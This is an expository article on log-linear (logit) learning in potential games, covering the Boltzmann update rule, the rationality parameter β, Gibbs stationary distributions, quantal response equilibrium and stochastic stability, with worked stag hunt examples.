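# Log-linear learning in potential games: the Boltzmann update rule, its rationality parameter, and what it converges to

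## Games with a potential function, and the problem of many equilibria

Log-linear learning is a rule for games that the same players play repeatedly. In each round, one player, picked at random, chooses again, taking each option with a probability that rises with its payoff. The rationality parameter, β, sets how much payoffs count. At β = 0 the player chooses uniformly at random, and at very high β it nearly always takes the option that pays most. Economists use the rule to model people who usually, but not always, do what is best for them. Engineers program it into machines that must coordinate without a central controller. The strongest results about the rule concern potential games, in which a single function of everyone's actions captures every player's incentives.

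A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each of them, and a numerical payoff for each player that depends on everyone's actions. The action profile is the list of actions that all players are currently playing. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes repeated play that starts from some action profile. In each round, one player is drawn uniformly at random and chooses an action by some learning rule, while the others keep theirs. This opportunity to choose again is called a revision. The players are short-sighted, so whoever revises considers what the others are doing now but not how they might react later.

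A best response is an action that gives a player its highest payoff while the others' actions stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is an action profile in which every player is already playing a best response, so that nobody gains by switching alone. (Game theorists add the word "pure" when they need to set this apart from equilibria in which players randomise.)

### The stag hunt

Two hunters can each go after a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Write 1 for the stag and 0 for the hare. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) uses a version in which a player who chooses 1 loses θ, the difficulty of the task, and gains 1 if the other player also chooses 1. A player who chooses 0 gets 0 whatever the other does. The table below shows the payoffs for θ = 0.3. Its last column gives the potential,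 which the next paragraphs explain.

| Actions (player 1, player 2) | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Potential Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| (1,0) | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| (0,1) | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both (1,1) and (0,0) are Nash equilibria for any θ from 0 to 1. If θ is above 1, the stag is never worth the effort, so only (0,0) is an equilibrium; if θ is negative, only (1,1) is.

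The game extends to any number of players on a network. Each player takes the same action towards all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs, so that player i receives

u_i = a_i × (sum of the neighbours' actions − θ × number of neighbours),

where a_i is the player's own action, 0 or 1. The best response is therefore to play 1 when the share of neighbours playing 1 is above θ, and 0 when it is below.

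### What makes a game a potential game

A game is an exact potential game, or simply a potential game, if there is a single function Φ of the action profile such that whenever one player switches action and the others don't, the change in Φ equals the change in that player's payoff. Φ is called a potential function. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced the concept in 1996. In one weaker kind of potential game, only the signs of the two changes have to agree.

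For the two-player stag hunt the function is

Φ = a₁a₂ − θ(a₁ + a₂).

In the table, if player 1 moves from 0 to 1 while player 2 plays 1, player 1's payoff rises from 0 to 0.7, and Φ rises from −0.3 to 0.4, also by 0.7. If player 2 plays 0, the same move lowers both player 1's payoff and Φ by 0.3. Φ is not the total payoff, which at (1,1) is 1.4. On a network, Φ is the number of links with a 1 at both ends, minus θ times the summed neighbour counts of all players at 1. Wang and colleagues prove that this is a potential function on every undirected network. Their formula adds a constant (θ for two players), which makes no difference because only changes in Φ matter.

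Players in a potential game can prefer different equilibria. Maddux and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose A or B. Players 1 and 2 receive 5 and 2 at (A,A), 1 and 4 at (B,B), −1 and −2 at (A,B), and −5 and −4 at (B,A). Player 1 prefers the equilibrium (A,A) and player 2 prefers (B,B), but the game still has a potential, which is 4 at (A,A), 2 at (B,B), 0 at (A,B) and −6 at (B,A).

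Not every game has a potential function. If players switch actions one at a time and end up back at the starting profile, the movers' gains in a potential game must sum to zero, because Φ returns to its starting value. In the stag hunt, the loop from (0,0) through (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1) back to (0,0) gives −0.3 + 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0. *Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-player game that fails this test. Two cars reach a crossing and each announces low or high priority. The car with the higher priority goes first, car A goes first in a tie, and the car that waits loses 1. If both start at low, car B gains 1 by raising its priority, and car A then gains 1 by raising its own. B then returns to low and loses nothing, since it was already waiting, and A returns to low and also loses nothing, so the gains around the loop sum to 2.

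The difference is that in the stag hunt, one player's choice of 1 is worth as much to its partner as the partner's is to it. The crossing lacks this symmetry because exactly one car has to wait. Even so, Lin and colleagues show that players in their game who switch only when they gain always stop switching eventually, so players can settle in a game without an exact potential.

### Where best-response play stops

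When a player in a potential game switches actions alone, the change in their payoff equals the change in Φ. The pure Nash equilibria are therefore the profiles where no single switch raises Φ. Every finite potential game has at least one pure Nash equilibrium, because it has at least one profile with the highest Φ, called a potential maximizer. Rock-paper-scissors has no pure Nash equilibrium, so it is not a potential game.

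The same equality shows why best-response dynamics, in which players revise one at a time and each moves to a best response, must stop. If players stay put when their current action is already a best response, every move raises Φ, so play can never return to a profile it has left. Since there are finitely many profiles, the moves eventually end, and they can end only at a profile where no player wants to move, which is a Nash equilibrium.

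The equilibrium that play reaches can depend on chance. Suppose the two-player stag hunt starts at (1,0) and a coin toss decides which player is drawn first. If player 1 is drawn, it gives up the stag and play stops at (0,0), where both earn nothing. If player 2 is drawn, it joins in and play stops at (1,1), where both earn 0.7.

Larger networks can have more equilibria where play gets stuck. Take eight players in two groups of four, with every pair in the same group linked and a single link between the groups, and keep θ = 0.3. The four equilibria are everybody at 0, everybody at 1, and two split profiles in which one group plays 1 and the other plays 0. In a split profile, the player in the group at 0 who has the outside link sees one neighbour in four playing 1, which is below 30%, so it stays at 0. The player at the other end of that link sees three in four and stays at 1. The potential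 is 0 with everybody at 0, 5.2 with everybody at 1, and 2.1 in the split profiles. Play that reaches a split profile remains there, even though moving everybody to 1 would make five players better off and nobody worse off.

Rearranging the potential shows why split profiles rank below the best uniform one. Φ equals (½ − θ) times the sum of the neighbour counts of the players at 1, minus half the number of links whose two ends disagree, so disagreement always lowers it. Wang and colleagues use this form to prove that on any connected network the potential maximizer is uniform: all at 1 if θ is below ½, all at 0 if θ is above ½, and either one at exactly ½. Best-response play need not reach a potential maximizer.

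The starting choices of a few players can determine where the whole population ends up, as an example in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (Blume, 1993) shows. The players sit on a square grid with four neighbours each, and they revise at random moments, always to a best response. In the stag hunt, this example corresponds to θ below ¼, where one neighbour at 1 is enough to make 1 the best response. If two neighbouring players start at 1, both stay there, their neighbours join at their next revision, and in a finite population everybody ends at 1. If nobody starts at 1, everybody stays at 0. If exactly one player starts at 1, the population ends at 1 with probability 4/5. The outcome depends on whether that player or one of its four neighbours revises first, since a neighbour would switch to 1, whereas the lone player would switch to 0.

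*Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2010) lists this dependence on the starting point among the reasons why Nash equilibrium can be a poor description of how self-interested players behave. An analyst who does not know the starting point can study the worst or best equilibrium, but play may end in a different one. Other common learning rules do not settle which equilibrium occurs either. Maddux and colleagues mention two besides best-response play that reach equilibrium in potential games: no-regret algorithms, which keep a player's average payoff close to that of the best fixed action in hindsight, and fictitious play, in which players respond to how often the others have used each action. They wrote in 2024 that log-linear learning was the only rule known to lead to the potential maximizer. Researchers took it up largely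 for this reason, as a way to predict which equilibrium a population ends in.

### Play as a Markov chain

The answer is the share of time spent at each action profile, and understanding it requires the idea of a Markov chain. A Markov chain is a process that moves at random among a set of states, where the probabilities of the next move depend only on the present state. Repeated play is a Markov chain as long as the revising player looks only at what the others are doing now. The states are the action profiles, and each round is one step.

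Best-response play in the two-player stag hunt is a Markov chain with four states. From either mismatched state it moves to (1,1) or (0,0) with probability one half each, and it never leaves either of those two states.

Now suppose a revising player mistakenly chooses the action that is not its best response one time in ten. From either equilibrium, play then moves to a mismatch with probability 0.1 per round. From a mismatch, it moves to each equilibrium with probability 0.45 and otherwise stays where it is. If play starts at (0,0), after one round it is there with probability 90% and at a mismatch with probability 10%. After two rounds the probabilities are 85.5% for (0,0), 10% for a mismatch and 4.5% for (1,1). They keep shifting towards 45%, 10% and 45%, and would stay at those values because as much probability would flow into each state as out of it in every round.

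A distribution with this property is called a stationary distribution, and it also gives the long-run share of time that play spends in each action profile. A start at (1,1) leads to the same 45%, 10% and 45%, and from either start the gap between the two equilibria's probabilities falls below one percentage point after 44 rounds. A finite game has exactly one stationary distribution, and play approaches it from every start, if every revising player has some chance, however small, of taking each of its actions. Play can then get from any profile to any other, one player at a time, and it can also stay where it is, which rules out a fixed cycle. Best-response play without mistakes cannot leave an equilibrium, so it cannot get from every profile to every other.

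Play keeps changing even after its distribution becomes stationary. Blume stresses that a population whose members keep making mistakes will drift far from the equilibrium it favours infinitely often, even if the mistakes are very rare. The stationary distribution gives only the long-run share of time that play spends in each state.

If players make mistakes at a flat rate of one in ten, long-run play no longer depends on where it starts, but in this game it spends 45% of its time at each equilibrium, so neither is selected. A flat rate also makes all mistakes equally likely, although a player who wrongly leaves (1,1) gives up 0.7 and one who wrongly leaves (0,0) gives up only 0.3. In log-linear learning, the odds of a mistake fall exponentially with the payoff the player gives up, so players leave (0,0) more readily than (1,1), and play spends more of its time at (1,1). In potential games,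 the long-run share of time spent at each action profile depends only on Φ and β, and follows what physicists call the Gibbs distribution.

### Origin in statistical physics

In physics, the Gibbs distribution gives the probability of each arrangement of many particles. In a standard model, the particles sit on a grid and influence only their neighbours. Konno and Ioannides (2018), in *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games*, trace the first use of these ideas in economics to a 1974 paper by Hans Föllmer. They credit Lawrence Blume with later recognising that the Gibbs distribution can also describe people who make logit choices, choosing each option with probability proportional to an exponential function of its payoff.

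Blume's *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (*Games and Economic Behavior*, 1993) treats players like particles. Each occupies a point on a grid, interacts directly with a few neighbours, and affects everyone else only through chains of neighbours. Blume studied several rules for revising strategies, including best response and random choice, and asked which equilibrium of a coordination game play favours when random choice is close to best response.

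Others added persistent noise to models of adaptation at about the same time, including Dean Foster and Peyton Young in 1990 and Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob in 1993. Blume reports that in two-action coordination games, a wide range of these models favour the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is safer for a player unsure of what the other will do. But the result depends on how the noise enters the model.

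Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks*, trace the modern use of log-linear learning in games to Blume's article. They also note that computer scientists study the same process under the name logit dynamics, mostly asking how fast it converges. Auletta and colleagues work in that tradition and use the definition above, in which a player chosen uniformly at random revises their action, with probabilities weighted exponentially by payoff.

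## The update rule and its rationality parameter

### One round

In log-linear learning, the player drawn to revise, call it i, works out what each of its available actions would pay against the others' current actions. It then picks action a with probability

p(a) = exp(β u(a)) / Σ_b exp(β u(b)),

where u(a) is the payoff of a given what the others are doing now, and the sum runs over all of i's actions, including a. This formula has the name softmax, because it is a softened way of picking the maximum. The action that i was playing before the draw has no special status, so i keeps it with the same probability with which it would have switched to it.

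In the two-player stag hunt with θ = 0.3, suppose β is 10, both players are hunting hares, and the draw picks player 1. The stag would pay −0.3 and the hare pays 0, so the weights are exp(−3) ≈ 0.05 and exp(0) = 1, and player 1 switches to the stag with probability 4.7%. If player 1 switches and the next draw picks player 2, the stag would pay 0.7 and the hare still pays 0, so player 2 also switches with probability 99.9%. Play has then moved from the worse equilibrium to the better one. If the second draw had picked player 1 again, player 1 would have gone back to the hare with probability 95.3%.

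A revising player must know the payoff of each of its actions, including those it did not play. Maddux and colleagues call this full-information feedback. Variants of the rule need less information. In the stag hunt, a player can calculate these payoffs from θ and its neighbours' current actions. It doesn't need to know the other players' payoffs, the earlier history of play, the network beyond its neighbours, or that the game has a potential.

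### Payoff gaps and the scale of β

Dividing p(a) by p(b) cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

ln( p(a) / p(b) ) = β ( u(a) − u(b) ).

The rule is called log-linear because the logarithm of the odds of choosing one action over another is linear in the payoff gap between them. Blume (1994) describes the rule by this property in *How Noise Matters*. Each increase of 1/β in the gap multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

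The table applies this to a choice between two actions. A player in the stag hunt faces a gap of 0.3 when its partner hunts hares and 0.7 when its partner hunts the stag.

| β | Odds of better to worse action, gap 0.3 | Probability of worse action, gap 0.3 | Probability of worse action, gap 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.35 to 1 | 42.6% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 20 to 1 | 4.7% | 0.09% |
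| 50 | 3.3 million to 1 | 3 in 10 million | 6 in 10 quadrillion |

At β = 1 the player does little better than a coin toss. Raising β from 10 to 50 makes the mistake that loses less payoff about 155,000 times rarer. If the error rate did not depend on payoffs, the last two columns would be identical.

Two actions with the same payoff are equally likely at every β. For example, a stag hunter with ten neighbours, three of whom play 1, gets a payoff of 0 from either action when θ = 0.3, so it picks each with probability one half even at β = 50. If several actions tie for the highest payoff, they share the probability equally as β goes to infinity.

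Adding actions to a player's choices leaves the odds between any two existing actions unchanged but lowers the probability of each. If a player has one best action and 100 alternatives whose payoffs are each 0.3 lower, then at β = 10 the best action is 20 times as likely as any single alternative, but the player picks it only 17% of the time. With just one alternative, the same β gives 95%, and reaching 95% with 100 alternatives takes a β of about 25. A β that makes players reliably choose the best of a few actions can therefore be too low when they have many.

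Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change its choice probabilities, because it multiplies every term in the formula by the same factor. The constant can differ between players and can depend on what the others do. For example, giving player 1 a bonus whenever player 2 hunts the stag would leave player 1's choice probabilities the same, because player 1's own choice doesn't affect whether it gets the bonus.

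Doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling β, because β only appears multiplied by a payoff. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which fits such a parameter to the play of language models, notes that the parameter has units of one over payoff. A β of 10 for payoffs in dollars is therefore a β of 0.1 for the same payoffs in cents. A value of β is meaningful only with a payoff scale, and Maddux and colleagues fix theirs by requiring all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Best response does not depend on the scale because, as Lin and colleagues observe, it ignores the size of payoff differences.

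On a network, the payoff scale can differ from player to player. The stag hunt adds up payoffs over neighbours, so when half of a player's neighbours hunt the stag, the payoff gap is 0.4 for a player with two neighbours and 1.6 for a player with eight. At β = 1, the first picks the stag with probability 60% and the second with probability 83%.

Players with different values of β behave exactly like players who share one β but have differently scaled payoffs, and this scaling can leave the game without an exact potential. With β = 10 for player 1 and β = 5 for player 2, the moving players' scaled gains around the stag hunt's loop are −3, 3.5, −7 and 1.5, which sum to −5 instead of zero. The exact long-run result for potential games therefore assumes that all players have the same β.

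### Two ways to derive the formula

Many other functions would also make better actions more likely. The exponential one follows from either of two quite different assumptions.

One is that the player trades payoff against randomness. Let it choose the probabilities p(a) themselves, so as to maximize

Σ_a p(a) u(a) + H(p)/β, where H(p) = −Σ_a p(a) ln p(a).

The first term is the expected payoff. H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the choice is: it is 0 if the player is certain to take one action and ln 2, about 0.69, if it tosses a fair coin between two. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the maximum requires the derivative of this objective with respect to p(a) to be the same number c for every action:

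u(a) − (ln p(a) + 1)/β = c.

Solving for p(a) gives a constant times exp(βu(a)), and normalizing gives the softmax formula. This is the only maximum because entropy is strictly concave. Every action gets positive probability because entropy rises at an infinite rate as probability first moves to an unused action.

In the stag hunt, a player at β = 10 whose partner hunts hares would earn 0 by always hunting hares too. The softmax player hunts the stag 4.7% of the time, which lowers its average payoff by 0.0142, but its choice has an entropy of 0.191, which contributes 0.0191 after division by β. Its payoff plus this entropy term is therefore 0.0049, compared with 0 for always hunting hares. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) derives the rule from entropy in this way and writes λ for 1/β, the amount of payoff that the player would give up for one more unit of entropy.

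The other derivation has no taste for randomness in it. Suppose the player always takes the action that looks best, but judges each action by u(a) + ε(a)/β, where the ε(a) are independent random terms from the Gumbel distribution. The probability that a Gumbel term is at most x is exp(−exp(−x)). This distribution is also known as the extreme value distribution. The lecture notes *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) use two of its properties, which give the formula in two steps:

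1. The largest of several independent Gumbel terms, each shifted by its own constant, is again a shifted Gumbel term. Multiply all payoffs by β and look at the rivals of action a. The probability that all of them stay below x is the product of the factors exp(−exp(−(x − βu(b)))). That product equals exp(−S exp(−x)), where S is the sum of exp(βu(b)) over the rivals. The best rival therefore behaves like a single action with a scaled payoff of ln S.
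2. The difference between two independent Gumbel terms follows the logistic distribution, so an action with scaled payoff v beats one with scaled payoff w with probability 1/(1 + exp(w − v)). Putting in βu(a) and ln S gives exp(βu(a)) / (exp(βu(a)) + S), which is the softmax formula.

The noise in each judgement has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. At β = 10 that is 0.13, and the difference between two judgements has a standard deviation of 0.18, so a player usually, but not always, chooses the better of two actions whose true utilities differ by 0.3.

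Economists call this second model discrete choice, and its choice probabilities the logit model. The textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) splits each option's value into a part the researcher knows and a part the researcher treats as random. It credits Daniel McFadden with proving the converse in 1974, that logit choice probabilities imply an extreme value distribution for the random part. With a different distribution, the player would still favour better actions, but the log-odds would no longer be exactly linear in the payoff gap.

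The derivation also depends on the noise being independent. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* assumes independence across options and across people. For repeated games, Blume adds independence across occasions, so a player draws fresh noise at every revision. A hunter with a lasting dislike of cold forests would break this assumption by leaning towards the hare every time. Counting the dislike as part of that hunter's payoff restores the assumption.

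### What β stands for

Researchers explain the randomness in this formula in different ways. Maddux and colleagues interpret β as a measure of rationality. Wang and colleagues do too, and they attribute limited rationality to people's limited powers of thought, robots' limited computing power, and mistakes in carrying out a correctly chosen action. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, treat β as inverse noise and attribute players' errors to partial knowledge of the game and its current state. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, traces models of random choice back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. He lists three justifications for them: experimentation, random preferences and, most important in his view, limits to rationality that the model leaves out.

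*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) studies a game to which authors submit strategies. In this setting, it interprets β as how much the shared payoff counts relative to individual differences between authors, rather than as a measure of limited rationality. It argues that even ideally rational authors differ in private context, secondary goals and judgement calls, and that β stays finite as long as authors differ at all.

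The choice probabilities are the same whether the noise is read as mistakes or as passing preferences, but the reading changes whether the players are losing anything. At β = 10, a player whose partner hunts hares hunts stag in 4.7% of revisions. If these stag hunts are mistakes, the player loses an average of 0.0142 per revision. If they reflect passing preferences that make the stag more attractive on those occasions, the player gains an average of 0.0049 per revision over always hunting hares, the same figure as in the entropy derivation. Choice data alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases, so an analyst who wants to say how much better off people would be with a higher β needs other evidence of which one applies.

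An engineer can set β. Machines can compute an exact best response, and the engineer can make them occasionally depart from it so that the group does not get stuck at a poor equilibrium. Maddux and colleagues give a formula for how large β must be to bring the expected potential within a chosen distance of its maximum. Wang and colleagues instead treat β as a limit that the designer cannot change, and adjust the network.

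A fitted β can mix several of these sources. Language models pick their words with a softmax whose temperature the provider or user can set, so *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* warns that its estimates combine the model's preferences with the provider's settings.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Quantal response equilibrium also uses the softmax formula and is easy to confuse with log-linear learning. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced it in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, which studies players who choose with noise and assume that everyone else does too. In the logit version, each player's choice probabilities follow the softmax formula, but the payoffs in it are averaged over the other players' choice probabilities. An equilibrium is a fixed point, where each player's probabilities are the noisy response to everyone else's. McKelvey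 and Palfrey proved that one always exists and that these equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes.

Wang and colleagues point out that a player in log-linear learning responds to its neighbours' actual actions rather than to their mixed strategies (the probabilities with which they choose each action). Log-linear learning also proceeds over repeated rounds, whereas a quantal response equilibrium is an unchanging set of choice probabilities.

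In the two-player stag hunt, suppose each player hunts the stag with probability x. The stag then pays x − θ on average, and x is an equilibrium if

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − θ))).

At θ = 0.3 and β = 1 the solution is x = 0.566. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) uses the fact that a logit equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game with altered payoffs, in which each action earns an extra −ln(its probability)/β, a premium that is larger for rarer actions. Here the stag earns 0.266 plus a premium of 0.569, and the hare earns 0 plus 0.835, so both total 0.835 and neither is the better choice.

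The equation can have more than one solution, but not if β is below 4. One player's probability of hunting the stag changes by at most β/4 for each unit of change in the payoff gap, and the gap changes one for one with the partner's probability. A β below 4 therefore makes each response smaller than the change that caused it. If there were two different equilibria, responding to each would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are, which is impossible.

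*Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Tongxi Wang, 2026, not the Wang of the stag hunt paper) proves the general version for games with any number of actions whose payoffs are linear in the others' probabilities. The condition depends on how strongly the players' probabilities feed back on payoffs, ignoring changes that shift all of a player's payoffs equally. If β times this strength is below 2, there is exactly one fixed point, and repeated responses converge to it from any start. Standard conditions had required the product to be below 1. In the two-player stag hunt the strength is ½ for every θ, so the condition is again β < 4. If every player has d neighbours, it becomes β < 4/d.

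No larger constant would work for all games, because the stag hunt with θ = ½ has one equilibrium up to β = 4 and three above it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When one action has an advantage, the equilibrium stays unique up to a larger β, which is about 11 at θ = 0.3.

Some games have only one equilibrium at every finite β. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) proves this for networks of players whose payoffs always sum to zero. The proof supposes that there are two equilibria and subtracts the logarithms of their softmax equations. The result is that a measure of the distance between the equilibria, divided by β, equals a combination of sums of all players' payoffs. Those sums are zero, so the two equilibria are the same. The stag hunt can have several equilibria because each player's move towards an action makes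 that action better for the others.

Log-linear learning has a single long-run distribution at every finite β, even in games where quantal response equilibrium has several solutions. In the two-player stag hunt, let x now be the long-run share of time that a player spends at 1. A revising player finds its partner at 1 with probability x and at 0 with probability 1 − x, so

x = x × (chance of picking 1 when the partner is at 1) + (1 − x) × (chance of picking 1 when the partner is at 0).

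Both probabilities are constants given by the softmax formula, so the equation is linear in x and has one solution. Osawa similarly finds that the equilibrium is unique in every large-population game where each member observes one randomly sampled opponent before making a logit choice. The table compares the two concepts at θ = 0.3.

| β | Probability of 1 in quantal response equilibrium | Long-run share of time at 1 in log-linear learning |
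|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.6% | 56.2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| 20 | 0.3%, 24.3% or over 99.99% | 99.97% |

Quantal response equilibrium and log-linear learning also differ in how often players disagree. In quantal response equilibrium the players choose independently, whereas in log-linear learning each player responds to the other's last choice. At θ = ½ and β = 8, there is a quantal response equilibrium in which both players choose each action with probability ½, so their actions differ half of the time. In log-linear learning with the same parameters, they differ in only 1.8% of rounds. Blume and Durlauf, in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, find the same contrast in a larger population where everybody wants to conform and neither action has an advantage. An even split is always an equilibrium if people respond to expected behaviour, but it is the least likely outcome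 if they respond to observed behaviour. In that second case, the two unanimous outcomes have nearly all the probability when β is large.

The two concepts differ less when each player interacts with many others, because the share of neighbours who play 1 then stays close to its expected value. Blume and Durlauf report that the two kinds of equilibrium converge as the range of interaction grows. *Graphon Design for Human-Machine Coordination under Bounded Rationality* (2026) studies the limiting case, using a stag hunt among a continuum of humans and machines with different values of β. It likens the point where learning settles to a quantal response equilibrium.

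## The long-run distribution of play, and how much rationality it needs

In a potential game, the long-run distribution of log-linear learning fits in one line:

μ(a) = exp(βΦ(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ_b exp(βΦ(b)).

Here a is an action profile, and μ(a) is the long-run share of time that play spends at a. The sum Z runs over all profiles and makes the shares add up to one. μ is the Gibbs distribution, and physicists call Z the partition function. The result goes back to Blume's *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction*. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* credits the proof below to Peyton Young.

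### The proof

Take two profiles a and b that differ only in the action of player i. Play moves from a to b in one round if the draw picks i, which has probability 1/N with N players, and i then chooses its action in b. The probability of this is

P(a→b) = (1/N) × exp(βu_i(b)) / S,

where S is the sum of exp(βu_i) over all of i's actions while the others' actions stay fixed. The others do the same thing in a as in b, so the move back has the same S:

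P(b→a) = (1/N) × exp(βu_i(a)) / S.

Dividing the first probability by the second cancels both 1/N and S:

P(a→b) / P(b→a) = exp(β(u_i(b) − u_i(a))) = exp(β(Φ(b) − Φ(a))).

The last step uses the potential property: only i has switched, so the change in i's payoff equals the change in Φ. The ratio μ(b)/μ(a) has the same value, because Z cancels. Therefore

μ(a) P(a→b) = μ(b) P(b→a).

This condition, called detailed balance, means that in the long run play moves from a to b exactly as often as from b to a. If a and b differ in more than one player's action, both transition probabilities are zero, so the condition holds.

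Detailed balance makes μ stationary. If play starts from μ, the probability of being at b after one round is Σ_a μ(a)P(a→b). By detailed balance this equals μ(b) Σ_a P(b→a), which is μ(b) because the transition probabilities from b sum to one. No other distribution is stationary, because at any finite β a revising player chooses each of its actions with positive probability.

The two-player stag hunt with θ = 0.3 and β = 10 illustrates the balance. Play is at (0,0) 1.8% of the time and moves from there to (1,0) with probability 2.4% per round. It is at (1,0) only 0.09% of the time, but moves back to (0,0) with probability 47.6%. Multiplying the share of time by the move probability gives about 0.0004 in both cases, so each move happens about four times in 10,000 rounds.

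### Where the assumptions enter

The proof needs exactly one player to revise per round because Φ tracks payoff changes only when a single player switches. If both hunters revised at once with β = 10, a jump from (0,0) to (1,1) would be about 2,700 times as likely as a jump back. The Gibbs distribution balances these jumps only if that ratio is exp(4), about 55.

It also needs every action to be available at every revision, because otherwise S may not cancel. If a robot can only step to a neighbouring position, its available actions depend on where it is, so S can differ between the move from a to b and the move back.

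Without an exact potential, probability can circulate. Auletta and colleagues illustrate this with Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ, with payoffs of 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Play spends a quarter of its time at each of the four profiles at every β, but moves between two profiles are more frequent in one direction than the other. At β = 1, play goes from (heads, heads) to (heads, tails) with probability 44%, and back with probability 6%. The shares stay constant because the same net flow of probability passes through each profile around the loop of four. Lin and colleagues find that when β is small, the Gibbs formula still gives approximately the right shares in a game of this kind, if Φ is the potential that comes closest to the players' incentives. The part of the incentives that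 no potential can represent then appears as the circulation.

The revising player does not have to be drawn uniformly. If player i is drawn with a fixed probability q_i, then q_i replaces 1/N in both directions and cancels in the same way. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, point out that the explicit calculation requires a highly structured environment, and ask how much of that structure is needed if one only wants play to concentrate on potential maximizers.

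### The stag hunt at different values of β

With θ = 0.3, the weights exp(βΦ) are exp(0.4β) for (1,1), 1 for (0,0) and exp(−0.3β) for each of the two mismatches.

| β | Share of time at (1,1) | Share of time at (0,0) | Share of time at a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| 5 | 83.6% | 11.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The odds of (1,1) against (0,0) are exp(0.4β), which is 1.5 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 10. At β = 1 the players are mismatched almost as often as they hunt the stag together, because each of the two mismatched profiles is about half as likely as (1,1).

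The share of (0,0) rises slightly before it falls. The derivative of log μ(a) with respect to β is Φ(a) minus the average potential under μ, so a profile's share rises with β as long as its potential is above that average. At β = 0 the average is −0.05, which is below the potential of (0,0), but by β = 1 it has risen above it, to 0.04. A potential maximizer is never below the average, so its share never falls as β rises.

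### A sampler without a coordinator

Physicists had already studied this process as Glauber dynamics, and statisticians know it as Gibbs sampling. Given a distribution over the joint states of many parts, each step picks one part at random and redraws its state from that distribution, conditional on the current states of the others. Auletta and colleagues show that for the Gibbs distribution of a potential game, each of these steps is a step of log-linear learning. With the others' actions fixed, the Gibbs distribution gives each of player i's actions a probability proportional to exp(βΦ). Φ differs from i's payoff only by an amount that doesn't depend on i's action, so this is the softmax formula.

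In a game without a potential, log-linear learning and Glauber dynamics differ. In Matching Pennies, the long-run distribution of log-linear learning is uniform, and Glauber dynamics for a uniform distribution would have each player toss a fair coin. Players who follow log-linear learning instead choose the winning side more than half the time, and play reaches the same uniform distribution by cycling through the outcomes.

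Sampling is useful because Z usually has too many terms to sum. With 50 players and two actions each, it has about 1.1 quadrillion. In log-linear learning, each player looks up its own payoffs without computing Z or Φ, and together the players produce samples from the right distribution. Akyol and Vasconcelos describe the rule as a distributed Gibbs sampler.

They also give the distribution a second description. Among all distributions ν over action profiles, the Gibbs distribution is the only one that maximizes

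E_ν[Φ] + H(ν)/β,

the expected potential plus the entropy divided by β. A single softmax player maximizes the same expression, with its own payoff in place of Φ and its own actions in place of the profiles. The proof can also be shorter than before. Let D(ν, μ) = Σ ν ln(ν/μ), a measure of how far ν is from the Gibbs distribution μ, which is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise. Since ln μ = βΦ − ln Z, the expression above equals

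(ln Z − D(ν, μ)) / β,

and this is highest when ν = μ. In physics −Φ is the energy and 1/β the temperature. The energy minus the temperature times the entropy is the free energy, so maximizing the expression means minimizing free energy.

In the stag hunt, a pair that always played (1,1) would score 0.4 on this measure at every β. At β = 1, the Gibbs distribution has an expected potential of 0.04, and the entropy term adds 1.34. At β = 10, its expected potential is 0.392 and the entropy term adds 0.010, so it scores only 0.002 higher than always playing (1,1).

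### Infinite β and stochastic stability

If Φmax is the highest potential, the long-run probability of any profile a, divided by that of a maximizer, is exp(−β(Φmax − Φ(a))). As β goes to infinity, this ratio goes to zero unless a is also a maximizer. In the limit, all the probability is on the potential maximizers, split equally if there are several.

A profile is stochastically stable if its long-run probability does not vanish as β goes to infinity. *Potential Games Design Using Local Information* (2018) states that under log-linear learning in a potential game, the stochastically stable profiles are exactly the potential maximizers. In the two-player stag hunt with θ = 0.3, only (1,1) is stochastically stable. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* finds that hunting hares is stochastically stable, because the hare profile has the higher potential in its version of the game.

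Some Nash equilibria disappear from long-run play as the rationality parameter grows. In the network of two groups of four, the split profiles are equilibria, but their long-run share goes to zero because the profile where everyone plays 1 has a higher potential.

The order of the limits matters because if β is infinite from the beginning, the players make only best responses, and the starting profile can again determine where they end up.

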